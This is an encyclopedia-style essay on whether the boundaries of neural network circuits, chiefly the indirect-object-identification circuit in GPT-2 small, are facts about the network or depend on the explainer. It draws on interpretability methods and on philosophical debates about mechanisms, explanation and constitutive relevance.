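# Realism and perspectivalism about the boundaries of neural network circuits

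## Circuits, mechanisms and the question of where one ends

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computations inside it. It usually explains a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces that behaviour. The circuit's boundary separates it from the rest of the network, which usually contains most of the components. Boundary realists hold that where this boundary lies is a fact about the network, at least once someone has fixed the behaviour to explain. Boundary perspectivalists hold that it depends, at least in part, on the question, interests or tools of whoever is explaining. Much of the vocabulary comes from philosophers of science, who have a similar dispute about mechanisms in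 cells and brains.

### A transformer as a graph

Much of the evidence comes from one small model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model rates it to come next. Inside a transformer, each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer adds to this vector. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

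Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a residual stream, a shared channel that every head and every MLP reads from and writes to. Writing means adding. If $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, then, in the notation of Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*,

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

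where $\Delta_h$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after that layer's heads have written to it. Since the stream is nothing but a sum, a researcher can take the sum apart again: the input to any component is the original encoding plus the separate contribution of each component before it. That gives a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. A small piece of algebra justifies treating heads as separate nodes. The usual description of a layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting the matrix into blocks, one per head, and adding up the products gives exactly the same numbers.

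GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The number of edges depends on how one counts. A head uses its input in three ways: to form a query (what this position is looking for), keys (what the other positions offer for matching) and values (what the head copies where they match). Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts the three inputs separately. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, each head in layer $b$ can read from $1 + 13b$ sources, namely the initial encoding and the thirteen components of every earlier layer. The MLP can read from those sources and from the twelve heads of its own layer as well, and the final output reads from all 157 sources. So the total is

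$$\sum_{b=0}^{11}\Big[\,36\,(1+13b) + (13+13b)\,\Big] + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

Any subset of these edges is a candidate circuit, which makes $2^{32{,}491}$ candidates.

Researchers can represent the same network with other graphs. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain that nodes can be whole layers, heads, single neurons or learned features, and that a graph can also give every path from input to output its own branch. The node, edge and path graphs of a given transformer are mathematically equivalent, but they allow different ways of separating a circuit from the rest of the network. By choosing a graph, researchers decide what can count as a part before they search for a circuit.

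### How researchers find a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier projects had followed more or less tacitly. Researchers pick a behaviour, collect prompts that bring it out, and choose a metric for how strongly the network shows it. They decide how finely to divide the network into components. Then they intervene on the components one at a time and discard as many as they can without losing the behaviour. They repeat this with slightly different prompts or a different division "until they are satisfied with the explanation".

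Most of the literature returns to one behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

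To learn which components matter, researchers need contrasting prompts. Those used by Wang and colleagues, called ABC prompts, keep the templates but put three unrelated names in the three slots, so the sentences remain grammatical but no longer have one right answer. The choice of contrast determines which components an experiment can find. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, such an experiment finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts and misses those that respond to both in the same way. Changing the names while keeping the pattern of repetition locates where the network represents which names are present, whereas breaking the repetition locates the components that detect a duplicate.

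Researchers interfere with a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with some other value and watching the metric. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, in their case ABC sentences from the same template. Averaging removes what varies across those sentences, such as which names occur, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. Resampling ablation, which many researchers call activation patching, uses the component's output from a run on one particular contrasting prompt.

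Patching can run in either direction. In noising, the researcher runs the ordinary prompt and patches in a value from a contrasting one. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the researcher runs the contrasting prompt and patches in a value from the ordinary one. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy cases to show that these tests can pick out different components. Suppose component C fires only if both A and B do. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. Now suppose C fires if either A or B does. Denoising finds all three, but noising A alone does nothing because B still activates C. A researcher who uses only one of the tests will therefore draw a smaller circuit in one of the two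 cases than the other test would give for the same wiring.

Neither test shows that a circuit is unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the habit of calling a patched set of components "the" mechanism for a behaviour when the experiment does not rule out that another set would have worked as well.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test its faithfulness by ablating the rest of the network and measuring how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured $|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$ and $F(M) = 3.56$, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. They therefore reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

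Much of this work is now automated. ACDC, an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards, corrupting one edge at a time and permanently deleting it if the output distribution changes by less than a threshold the user sets. On a task about completing years, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and people had already found all 68 by hand. Attribution patching takes less compute. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates track true patching only loosely ($R^2 = 0.27$ on the one task where they checked), yet across their tasks the method recovered hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did. Both papers treat hand-found circuits, including the IOI circuit, as the correct answer when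 scoring their methods, although Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include stray edges and miss important ones.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working back from the output. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes alone. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logits, then for heads that feed into those, and so on towards the input. They ended with 26 attention heads in seven classes.

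In the sentence about Mary and John, previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record its position. Induction heads produce much the same signal using the information the previous token heads copied. At the last word of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and pass it to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy the name they attend to most, now "Mary", into the output.

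Nobody designing the circuit would have included the remaining two classes. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, the opposite of what name movers do. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which limits its loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads move the name only when the regular name movers are knocked out. The researchers found them by accident when they ablated every name mover at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

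There is decent evidence that the labels describe something. Simulate a name mover attending fully to a name, and that name lands among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The account also suggested a way to trip the model up. If the network finds the answer by detecting a duplicate, then mentioning Mary twice should confuse it, and it does: with an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John leaves the error rate at 0.4%. (The authors concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.)

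The edge of the circuit is harder to defend than its middle. None of its 26 components is an MLP block, because Wang and colleagues chose to study attention heads and left every MLP running throughout. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them together made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit excludes parts that are collectively indispensable. To select the backup heads, the researchers knocked out the name movers, ranked heads by their direct influence, and kept the top eight, so the boundary here is a cutoff in a ranking. Ablation data alone also cannot settle whether a part that acts only when another part fails belongs to the mechanism at all. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the full one. It fell short on a further criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and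 the model to keep behaving alike when the same parts are knocked out of both. The full circuit also failed the hardest version of that test.

Later work has questioned whether the landmark 2022 circuit is the only one. Chen and colleagues produced two subgraphs of GPT-2 small that both perform IOI with 100% accuracy and share 4.1% of their edges, and Mahale found similarly little overlap between circuits found with different but defensible settings of the same tool. The meaning of "circuit" has also shifted. For Wang and colleagues, a circuit is the subgraph *responsible* for a behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" as an operational term for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that what qualifies will vary with the method.

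### A mechanism for what?

Philosophers of mechanism have also settled on the word "responsible". After a decade of competing definitions, many of them adopted a minimal one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) attributes to Stuart Glennan and others. It says that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that together they are responsible for the phenomenon. The definition deliberately does not require a mechanism to work regularly, serve a purpose, sit in one place or divide into neat modules. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers are looking for explanations of this kind, and the IOI circuit fits the definition well enough. Its parts are heads, their activities are attending, copying and suppressing,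 the edges give the organisation, and the phenomenon is the model's preference for the right name.

The definition describes a mechanism *for a phenomenon*. Every mechanism is a mechanism for something, a principle philosophers sometimes call Glennan's Law. A cell, for example, has one mechanism for making proteins and another for dividing, and the two may share parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relevance to the phenomenon therefore determines what is in a mechanism and what is outside it, and mechanisms need not come "pre-packaged" in nature.

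In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the 26 heads of the IOI circuit reproduce the occasional mistakes GPT-2 small makes on IOI sentences. Under mean ablation, the circuit agrees with the model on more than 99% of the prompts the model answers correctly but on only about 15% of those it gets wrong. They then searched for omitted heads to put back. An extension with 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh data and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Random extensions of the same size did worse. Although the network is the same, these heads look dispensable if the phenomenon is that GPT-2 small picks the right name, while many of them look like working parts if the phenomenon is that it picks the name it does, right or wrong.

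A realist can accept that there are two phenomena with two mechanisms, and hold that each mechanism had a boundary before anyone looked for it. On that view, the difficulties over MLPs, backup heads and cut-offs come from imprecise tools and loosely stated questions. A perspectivalist will reply that it is the explainer who makes the question more precise, and will doubt that doing so would eliminate the cut-offs. The two disagree about whether Wang and colleagues discovered the boundary of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small or imposed it.

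## How the ontic view of explanation differs from realism about boundaries

Whether researchers discover or impose a circuit's boundary is a different question from the better-known one of what a scientific explanation is, though the two are easily confused. According to the ontic conception, the explanation of a phenomenon is the mechanism itself. According to the epistemic conception, it is a description or model of the mechanism that gives somebody understanding. Realists and perspectivalists about boundaries can each accept either conception, even though realism may seem to require the ontic one and perspectivalism the epistemic one. A realist can hold that explanations are descriptions, because a description can report facts that don't depend on whoever wrote it, as a biography does when it gives its subject's date of birth. A perspectivalist can hold that the mechanism itself is the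 explanation, because something can exist in the world even if people decided where its edges are. An electoral district, for example, is a stretch of land whose edges were drawn by a committee.

### Is the mechanism the explanation?

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who was arguing against Carl Hempel. Hempel held that explaining an event meant giving an argument, with laws and initial conditions as premises and a description of the event as the conclusion. Salmon instead adopted a view of Alberto Coffa's, as Oleksowicz (2023) recounts in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*. On this view, what explains an event is whatever brought it about, and the sentences that people call explanations only report it. Salmon wrote that explanations in this sense "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

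The fullest defence is by Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*. He begins with ordinary speech. A lecturer called Jon explains the action potential, the electrical pulse by which neurons signal. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the pulse, explains it too, and so does Jon's mental picture of the process. In a different sense, so does the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" is an absurd sentence, which Craver takes as a sign that the word has more than one meaning. Only the meaning that fits the ions lets people say that some phenomena have explanations nobody has found, or explanations too complex for anyone ever to understand. (English may be partly to blame. Craver notes that the German verb *erklären*, which contains the idea of making clear, lacks this ambiguity.)

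How people use the word "explanation" is weak support for a theory, and Craver's stronger argument is about what makes an explanation good. Suppose Jon tells his class that black holes inside the cell produce action potentials. The students may follow him and repeat this in the exam, but they do not understand action potentials, because black holes do not produce them. Even an accurate description can fail to explain. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations accurately described how the membrane's conductance to ions changes with voltage, but did not explain how the membrane does this. To explain it, scientists had to discover channels that open and close with the voltage. Similarly, a model that predicts one neuron's activity from another's may predict very well but explain nothing if a third neuron drives both. Craver argues that these models fail because of what they describe or leave out, not because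 of their form, so a theory of good explanation has to look beyond representations to the mechanism. He writes that the explanation in the ontic sense consists of "all and only the relevant features" of that mechanism.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, accept that Salmon's mechanisms are "real systems in nature" but deny that mechanisms explain anything, because explaining is something scientists do with diagrams, descriptions, equations and simulations. They point out that a scientist who gives an incorrect mechanistic explanation still appeals to a mechanism, but not to one that operates in nature. Many mechanisms also operated long before anyone used them to explain anything. Wright (2012) adds that separating the content of an explanation from the words or pictures that carry it does not help the ontic view, since the content is itself a product of people's cognitive work.

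The ontic view also has a problem with evaluation. In *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018), Wright and van Eck observe that physical things, unlike representations, are not meant to meet any norm of goodness. Craver agrees that ontic explanations are never right or wrong and says they "just are". His critics take this as a reason not to call them explanations. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein says that explanations are supposed to answer why-questions, and that answers can be right or wrong.

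Craver's argument shows that whether an explanation is good depends on something in the world, but not that this something is itself an explanation. Oleksowicz objects that on any account explanations are about the world and depend on how it is, so this dependence cannot distinguish the ontic conception from others. Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording.

In 2013 Phyllis Illari suggested asking what constraints good explanations must meet, rather than what explanations are, and Oleksowicz describes how the debate has since shifted. Illari argued that good explanations must meet both ontic and epistemic constraints. A good mechanistic explanation describes the parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon, in a form that scientists can grasp, use and pass on. A scientist who points at something in the laboratory and says that it produces the phenomenon may be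 right and still have explained very little. Plato's picture of the soul as a chariot with two ill-matched horses illuminates inner conflict but describes no mechanism for it. Illari denied that either kind of constraint is more basic, because every argument for priority assumes which aim of explanation matters most. Craver can accept most of this, since he grants that the structure of the world does not determine how to draw a diagram or organise a lecture.

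The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy plays down the dispute even further. It says that some philosophers write in an ontic mode, about the causal structures themselves, and others in a representational mode, about the models that convey information about those structures. Confusion arises when readers lose track of which mode is being used. Craver and Illari wrote the entry with a third author, which gives this conciliatory reading some authority, although Hochstein describes the dispute as ongoing.

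### Four combinations

The ontic view does not settle where a mechanism ends. Illari warned that scientists often cannot tell whether a feature of an explanation reflects the mechanism or their own need for something simple and general. A boundary is one such feature. Wang and colleagues clearly set the cutoff for backup heads in the IOI circuit, but it is much less clear whether backup heads are part of the circuit because of how the network works or because the researchers chose to include them.

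The two disputes give four possible positions, illustrated here with GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John.

| | The boundary is independent of the explainer | The boundary depends partly on the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation is the mechanism** | The heads at work in the network explain the answer. There was a fact about which heads belong before anyone looked. | The heads at work in the network explain the answer. The researchers' interests help to determine which heads belong. |
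| **The explanation is a description** | The published account explains the answer. It is wrong to the extent that it omits heads that belong or includes heads that do not. | The published account explains the answer. Its list of heads can be complete only for some question or purpose. |

Salmon, and Craver in his 2014 work, come closest to holding both views. Salmon denied that explanations have any pragmatic dimension, at least outside human psychology, and "all and only the relevant features" describes something with a boundary. In later work with David Kaplan, which Oleksowicz quotes, Craver makes the boundary relative to a contrast. The complete mechanism for $P$ rather than $P'$ is the set of all and only the factors constitutively relevant to that difference, meaning the working components of the mechanism for it. Suppose $P$ is that GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John". Components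 that merely lead it to expect some name are excluded, because they raise both scores equally. They are included if the contrast is "Mary" rather than "the". A boundary realist can accept all of this, since the contrast only specifies the phenomenon more precisely and the network still determines which components belong to the mechanism. Craver doesn't fit this position completely, however, because elsewhere he argues that assigning a function to a mechanism involves the perspective of whoever assigns it.

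Bechtel and Abrahamsen show how an epistemic theorist can be a boundary realist. They hold that correct models accurately describe relevant aspects of the mechanism in the world. They also point out that mechanisms were operating before anyone explained them, which assumes that mechanisms don't need an explainer. They could add that the mechanisms already had their boundaries then, without changing their view of explanation. A description that left out a working part would then be incomplete because of a fact that doesn't depend on the person describing the mechanism.

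Bechtel and Abrahamsen do not quite say that the boundaries of mechanisms are real. Someone can believe that mechanisms are real without believing that their boundaries are, just as one can believe in a mountain without thinking there is a fact about where it stops. One of their examples is compatible with both realism and perspectivalism about boundaries. Yeast ferments sugar only when glucose and ADP (a molecule that cells use to store energy) are available and oxygen is not. Bechtel and Abrahamsen count these conditions as external, but add that such conditions often turn out to form an organised system, a larger mechanism that contains the original one. A realist will say that biologists who describe the larger mechanism have discovered a second boundary outside the first, while a perspectivalist will say that they have decided to draw the boundary further out.

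The best candidate for the bottom right is the "eikonic" conception that Bokulich defends in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016). Bokulich argues that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of a phenomenon, which belongs to a particular research programme. If relevance to the phenomenon fixes the boundary of a mechanism, and scientists' representations help to fix the phenomenon, then the boundary depends partly on those representations. This inference can fail, and it goes beyond Bokulich's claim, which is about what scientists explain and not directly about the boundaries of mechanisms. Oleksowicz borrows from Ronald Giere a comparison between models and maps, which show a region from a viewpoint that human interests determine. A sailor's chart and a geological map of the same coast leave out different things, but the coast's location doesn't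 depend on either map. Oleksowicz therefore thinks that our models can be both relative to us and objective.

### Can the explanation be the mechanism if its boundary is not real?

Someone can hold the ontic view and deny that boundaries are real, although this combination, in the top right of the table, looks contradictory. An easy way to do so is to give up the idea that mechanisms are what explain phenomena. Craver's list of structures in the world that might explain something includes laws, symmetries and statistical relevance relations. Someone could hold that a symmetry in the world explains a phenomenon and regard the boundaries of mechanisms as mere convention.

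The harder case is the view that the mechanism is the explanation and that its boundary depends on us. The electoral district is a fair comparison. The attention heads of GPT-2 small and their effects on one another exist regardless of who studies them. A researcher's interests pick out a portion of that causal structure, but the portion is still a thing in the world rather than a text. This view is therefore compatible with the bare ontic claim, but not with Salmon's claim that explanations have no pragmatic dimension.

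This is a bigger problem for Craver, who wants the ontic explanation to serve as the standard by which we judge models. If the boundaries of that explanation depend on the interests of whoever is judging, we can still say that Jon is wrong, since there are no black holes anywhere in the cell. But we can't say that a true description leaves out a part or includes one too many unless someone specifies a purpose. Completeness is then relative to a purpose, though accuracy is still objective. A defender could reply that each purpose picks out a different phenomenon with its own complete mechanism, but that is boundary realism again. The ontic view can therefore be coherently combined with perspectivalism about boundaries, but whoever combines them has to give up the "all and only" requirement.

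### What "ontic" means in interpretability

These distinctions matter for interpretability because Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include "ontic" in their definition of the field. They propose that mechanistic interpretability produces explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the larger software system that prompts it, samples from it or gives it tools. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces each step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps, and a falsifiable one yields predictions that a test could refute.

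Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Salmon for the term "ontic" and write that ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), instead requires explanations to refer to real entities within the model. This second wording treats explanations as descriptions, since entities such as ions and attention heads do not refer to anything. Their own example supports the second reading. Someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify this explanation as causal-mechanistic but not ontic, because there is no aether. An explanation that mentions a non-existent thing can only be a description. They also call explanations answers to why-questions and vehicles for understanding, as epistemic theorists do. Their "ontic" is best read as one of Illari's constraints on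 good descriptions, which Bechtel could accept.

The condition hardly helps to decide where a circuit's boundaries lie. Every head and every MLP block in GPT-2 small is real, so even a random subset of them contains only real entities. The condition therefore excludes the aether but no candidate circuit. The ban on gaps is more useful because it counts against a subgraph with no route from input to output, and arguably against the IOI circuit, which leaves the MLPs unexplained. But it can only give reasons to add components to a circuit, not to leave any out.

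Ayonrinde and Jaburi are instead realists about explanations, claiming that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. On their view, training leaves structure in a network, and a network that handles new inputs does so by computing over representations it has learned. In the account they adopt from Jacqueline Harding, a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the pattern misrepresent the property. The computations over these representations are the reason the network gives the output it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised account of these computations, for a given distribution of inputs, the *ur-explanation*.

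With that target in place they define explanatory faithfulness. Let $x_i$ be the network's activations at layer $i$, and $s_i$ the activations that a proposed explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is faithful over a distribution of inputs $D$ to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs from } D.$$

This standard is much stricter than faithfulness in Wang and colleagues' sense, which compares only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think one well-known account of how a small network does modular arithmetic meets it. They concede that some other published explanations do less well layer by layer.

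Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it unclear whether an ur-explanation is a mechanism or a description. They say that it is present in the trained network before anyone extracts it, which is what Salmon said of explanations in the ontic sense. But they also define it as idealised, a word that Craver reserves for representations. This ambiguity matters for boundaries because the computation in the network includes everything that happens there, whereas an idealised account leaves some of it out, and something has to determine which parts are left out.

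Ayonrinde and Jaburi do hold that the ur-explanation is unique. They support this with the no-miracles argument, associated with Hilary Putnam, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They first argue that a network's success on new data would be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations when someone intervenes on them, it would be miraculous if the explanation were nowhere near the ur-explanation. If both steps are right, there is reason to think that an ur-explanation exists and that successful explanations are close to it, but it does not follow that the ur-explanation is unique. If two incompatible explanations predicted the activations equally well, the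 same reasoning would support both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches.

Even a unique ur-explanation might not determine a unique boundary. Running the network and writing down each step produces a trace that matches the network perfectly at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the straightforward explanation, and reject it as neither concise nor illuminating. It meets their definition of faithfulness exactly, but it has no boundary within the network because it leaves nothing out. Somebody has to compress the trace to get a circuit, and on their account the best compression depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and on what the explanation is for. Someone who has to give guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer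 a model roughly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about what the network computes and something close to perspectivalists about how much of it a good explanation should include. Their view would commit them to unique circuit boundaries only if the ur-explanation itself determined what matters and what does not. They come closest to such a criterion when they identify structure with compressibility, which might separate what a network has learned from noise, but they do not develop this into a test of whether a given attention head belongs to a given circuit.

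On Makou and colleagues' operational definition, by contrast, any sparse subgraph that performs well enough is a circuit. Chen and colleagues' two barely overlapping subgraphs for IOI are then two circuits, and they do not conflict. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, there is a further question of which subgraph, if either, matches what the full network computes. The operational definition is not a form of perspectivalism, though, because whether a particular subgraph recovers 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation is a fact about GPT-2 small, even if nobody runs the test. Researchers choose the kind of ablation and decide what fraction counts as substantial, but the network's behavior then determines which subgraphs qualify, and several may. Someone who uses "circuit" this way can regard each circuit as entirely objective without supposing that there is a single correct boundary.

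## Tests for what belongs to a mechanism

Anyone who believes that a circuit has one correct boundary has to say what puts a component inside it. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* (2018), Kaiser lists what a good criterion must keep out: mere pieces of the system, correlates, redundant parts and background conditions. A toy network with three internal nodes shows how hard this is:

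$$a = x, \qquad b = 2a, \qquad c = 1, \qquad y = a + c.$$

The input $x$ is 0 or 1, and the network outputs "yes" if $y$ exceeds 1.5 and "no" otherwise. The phenomenon to be explained is that it outputs "no" for 0, where $y = 1$, and "yes" for 1, where $y = 2$. Node $a$ plainly belongs to the mechanism for this. Node $b$ responds to the input, but no other part of the network uses its value, so it does not affect the output. Node $c$ has the same value whatever the input, but without it the sum would never reach 1.5. Most people would leave $b$ out of the mechanism. They are likely to disagree about $c$, and the tests that philosophers have proposed also give conflicting results for it.

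### Natural boundaries

The simplest proposal is that a mechanism ends at a visible barrier, such as a cell membrane, an animal's skin or an insect's exoskeleton. Kaiser rejects it for two reasons. First, mechanisms often cross such barriers. The mechanism for muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre's membrane, and the mechanism by which a gecko sticks to a wall includes things that aren't part of the gecko. Second, the barriers enclose too much. A cell does many things at once, and most of its contents contribute nothing to any particular one of them.

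Neural networks have an unusually sharp natural boundary, since a file of weights and a list of operations specify the whole system. This boundary excludes the power supply and the temperature of the room but nothing inside the network, so it doesn't determine which of the network's components belong to a circuit. Nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all parts of the toy network, just as all 144 heads are parts of GPT-2 small.

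Another idea, which goes back to Herbert Simon, is to place a mechanism's boundary where interactions become weaker. Kaiser objects that researchers would have to choose a threshold, and that background conditions and idle side effects could still count as parts of the mechanism.

### Mutual manipulability

The test that philosophers have discussed most comes from Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, and he modelled it on what neuroscientists do. To find out whether a neuron takes part in a behaviour, they interfere with the neuron and watch the behaviour. They also set off the behaviour and record from the neuron. Let $S$ be a system, $\psi$ its behaviour, $X$ some entity and $\varphi$ what that entity does. As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) restate the test in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is constitutively relevant to $S$'s $\psi$-ing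 if

1. $X$ is part of $S$;
2. in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing; and
3. in the same conditions, some change to $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

The changes must come from ideal interventions, a notion Craver took from James Woodward. An intervention on one variable is ideal with respect to a second if any effect it has on the second comes only through the first. Craver also counted $X$ as irrelevant if neither kind of manipulation works. If only one works, it remains undecided whether $X$ is relevant.

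Interpretability researchers run both kinds of experiment. Ablating a head and watching the logit difference is bottom-up, because the researcher changes a part and observes the whole. Changing the prompt and watching the head is top-down. In the toy network, node $a$ passes both tests. Forcing it to 0 when $x = 1$ turns "yes" into "no", and changing $x$ changes $a$. Node $b$ passes only the top-down test, since it follows the input but has no effect on the output. Node $c$ passes only the bottom-up test, since forcing it to 0 turns "yes" into "no" but changing $x$ never changes $c$. Craver's explicit conditions therefore leave both $b$ and $c$ undecided, which is disappointing because these are the nodes that need a test.

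In practice Craver was stricter. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point to his treatment of blood flow. More blood flows to parts of the brain that are active during a task, but people could still perform the task without the increase. Craver concluded that the increase is not part of the mechanism, and the same reasoning would exclude $b$. People also could not complete a word from its first letters without a beating heart, but he counted the heartbeat as a background condition, which would exclude $c$.

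In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised the more basic objection that nothing can satisfy the third condition. What a whole system does consists in what its parts do, so nobody can change the whole without changing at least one part. An intervention on the whole therefore affects the parts directly rather than through the whole. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it changes several variables at once, and it is not ideal. For example, GPT-2 small's completing a sentence about Mary and John is just the activity of its heads and MLPs, so no one can alter the completing first and then see how that affects the heads. If mutual manipulability is only sufficient for relevance, it therefore never establishes that anything is relevant, and if it is also necessary, no mechanism has any components.

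### Between input and output

Craver and his co-authors respond by giving up the idea that a top-down experiment intervenes on a whole. In their example, an experimenter touches the head of the roundworm *C. elegans*, records from a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML and watches the worm back away. The touch is an input, $\psi_{\text{in}}$, and the backward movement is an output, $\psi_{\text{out}}$. Neither contains the neuron's firing, so it makes sense to ask whether the touch causes the firing and whether the firing causes the movement.

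Craver and colleagues therefore replace mutual manipulability with three experiments. In the first, the experimenter silences the neuron, touches the worm and checks whether the reversal fails or changes. In the second, the experimenter stimulates the neuron without touching the worm and checks whether the worm reverses. In the third, the experimenter touches the worm and checks whether the neuron responds as the worm reverses. They add a matching condition, which requires the activity produced or blocked in the neuron to be of the same kind as the activity it shows when someone touches the worm, and in an overlapping range. Without this condition, results could be combined misleadingly. For example, brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and firing that is fast enough can kill the neuron, but the brushing cannot kill it.

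If all these conditions hold, the experimenter has good evidence that the neuron is constitutively relevant, but the conditions don't define relevance. According to Craver and colleagues, relevance is causal betweenness, which means that a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers had already come to regard mutual manipulability as, at best, an account of how scientists test claims about relevance.

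This version fits interpretability very well. The prompt is $\psi_{\text{in}}$ and the logits are $\psi_{\text{out}}$. Noising a head is the inhibitory experiment, denoising it is the stimulating one, and recording from it while changing the prompt is the top-down one. The matching condition also gives a reason to use values from other prompts, because a head actually takes those values.

But silencing does not carry over so easily to attention heads. Neurons are often silent, whereas a head may never output a vector of zeros in normal use, so a researcher who wants to switch a head off must choose which output counts as off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how consistent and how specific language model circuits are, relies mainly on zero ablation but concedes that zero is an arbitrary choice.

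Craver and colleagues do not claim that their experiments find every component. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, so the inhibitory experiment detects nothing. Similarly, ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 small does little harm because backup heads compensate. Their other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. Without the bracket, pedalling does not move the bicycle. But pedalling does not change the bracket, and nobody can propel the bicycle by acting on the bracket. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component, and say that every mechanism needs stable structures like this.

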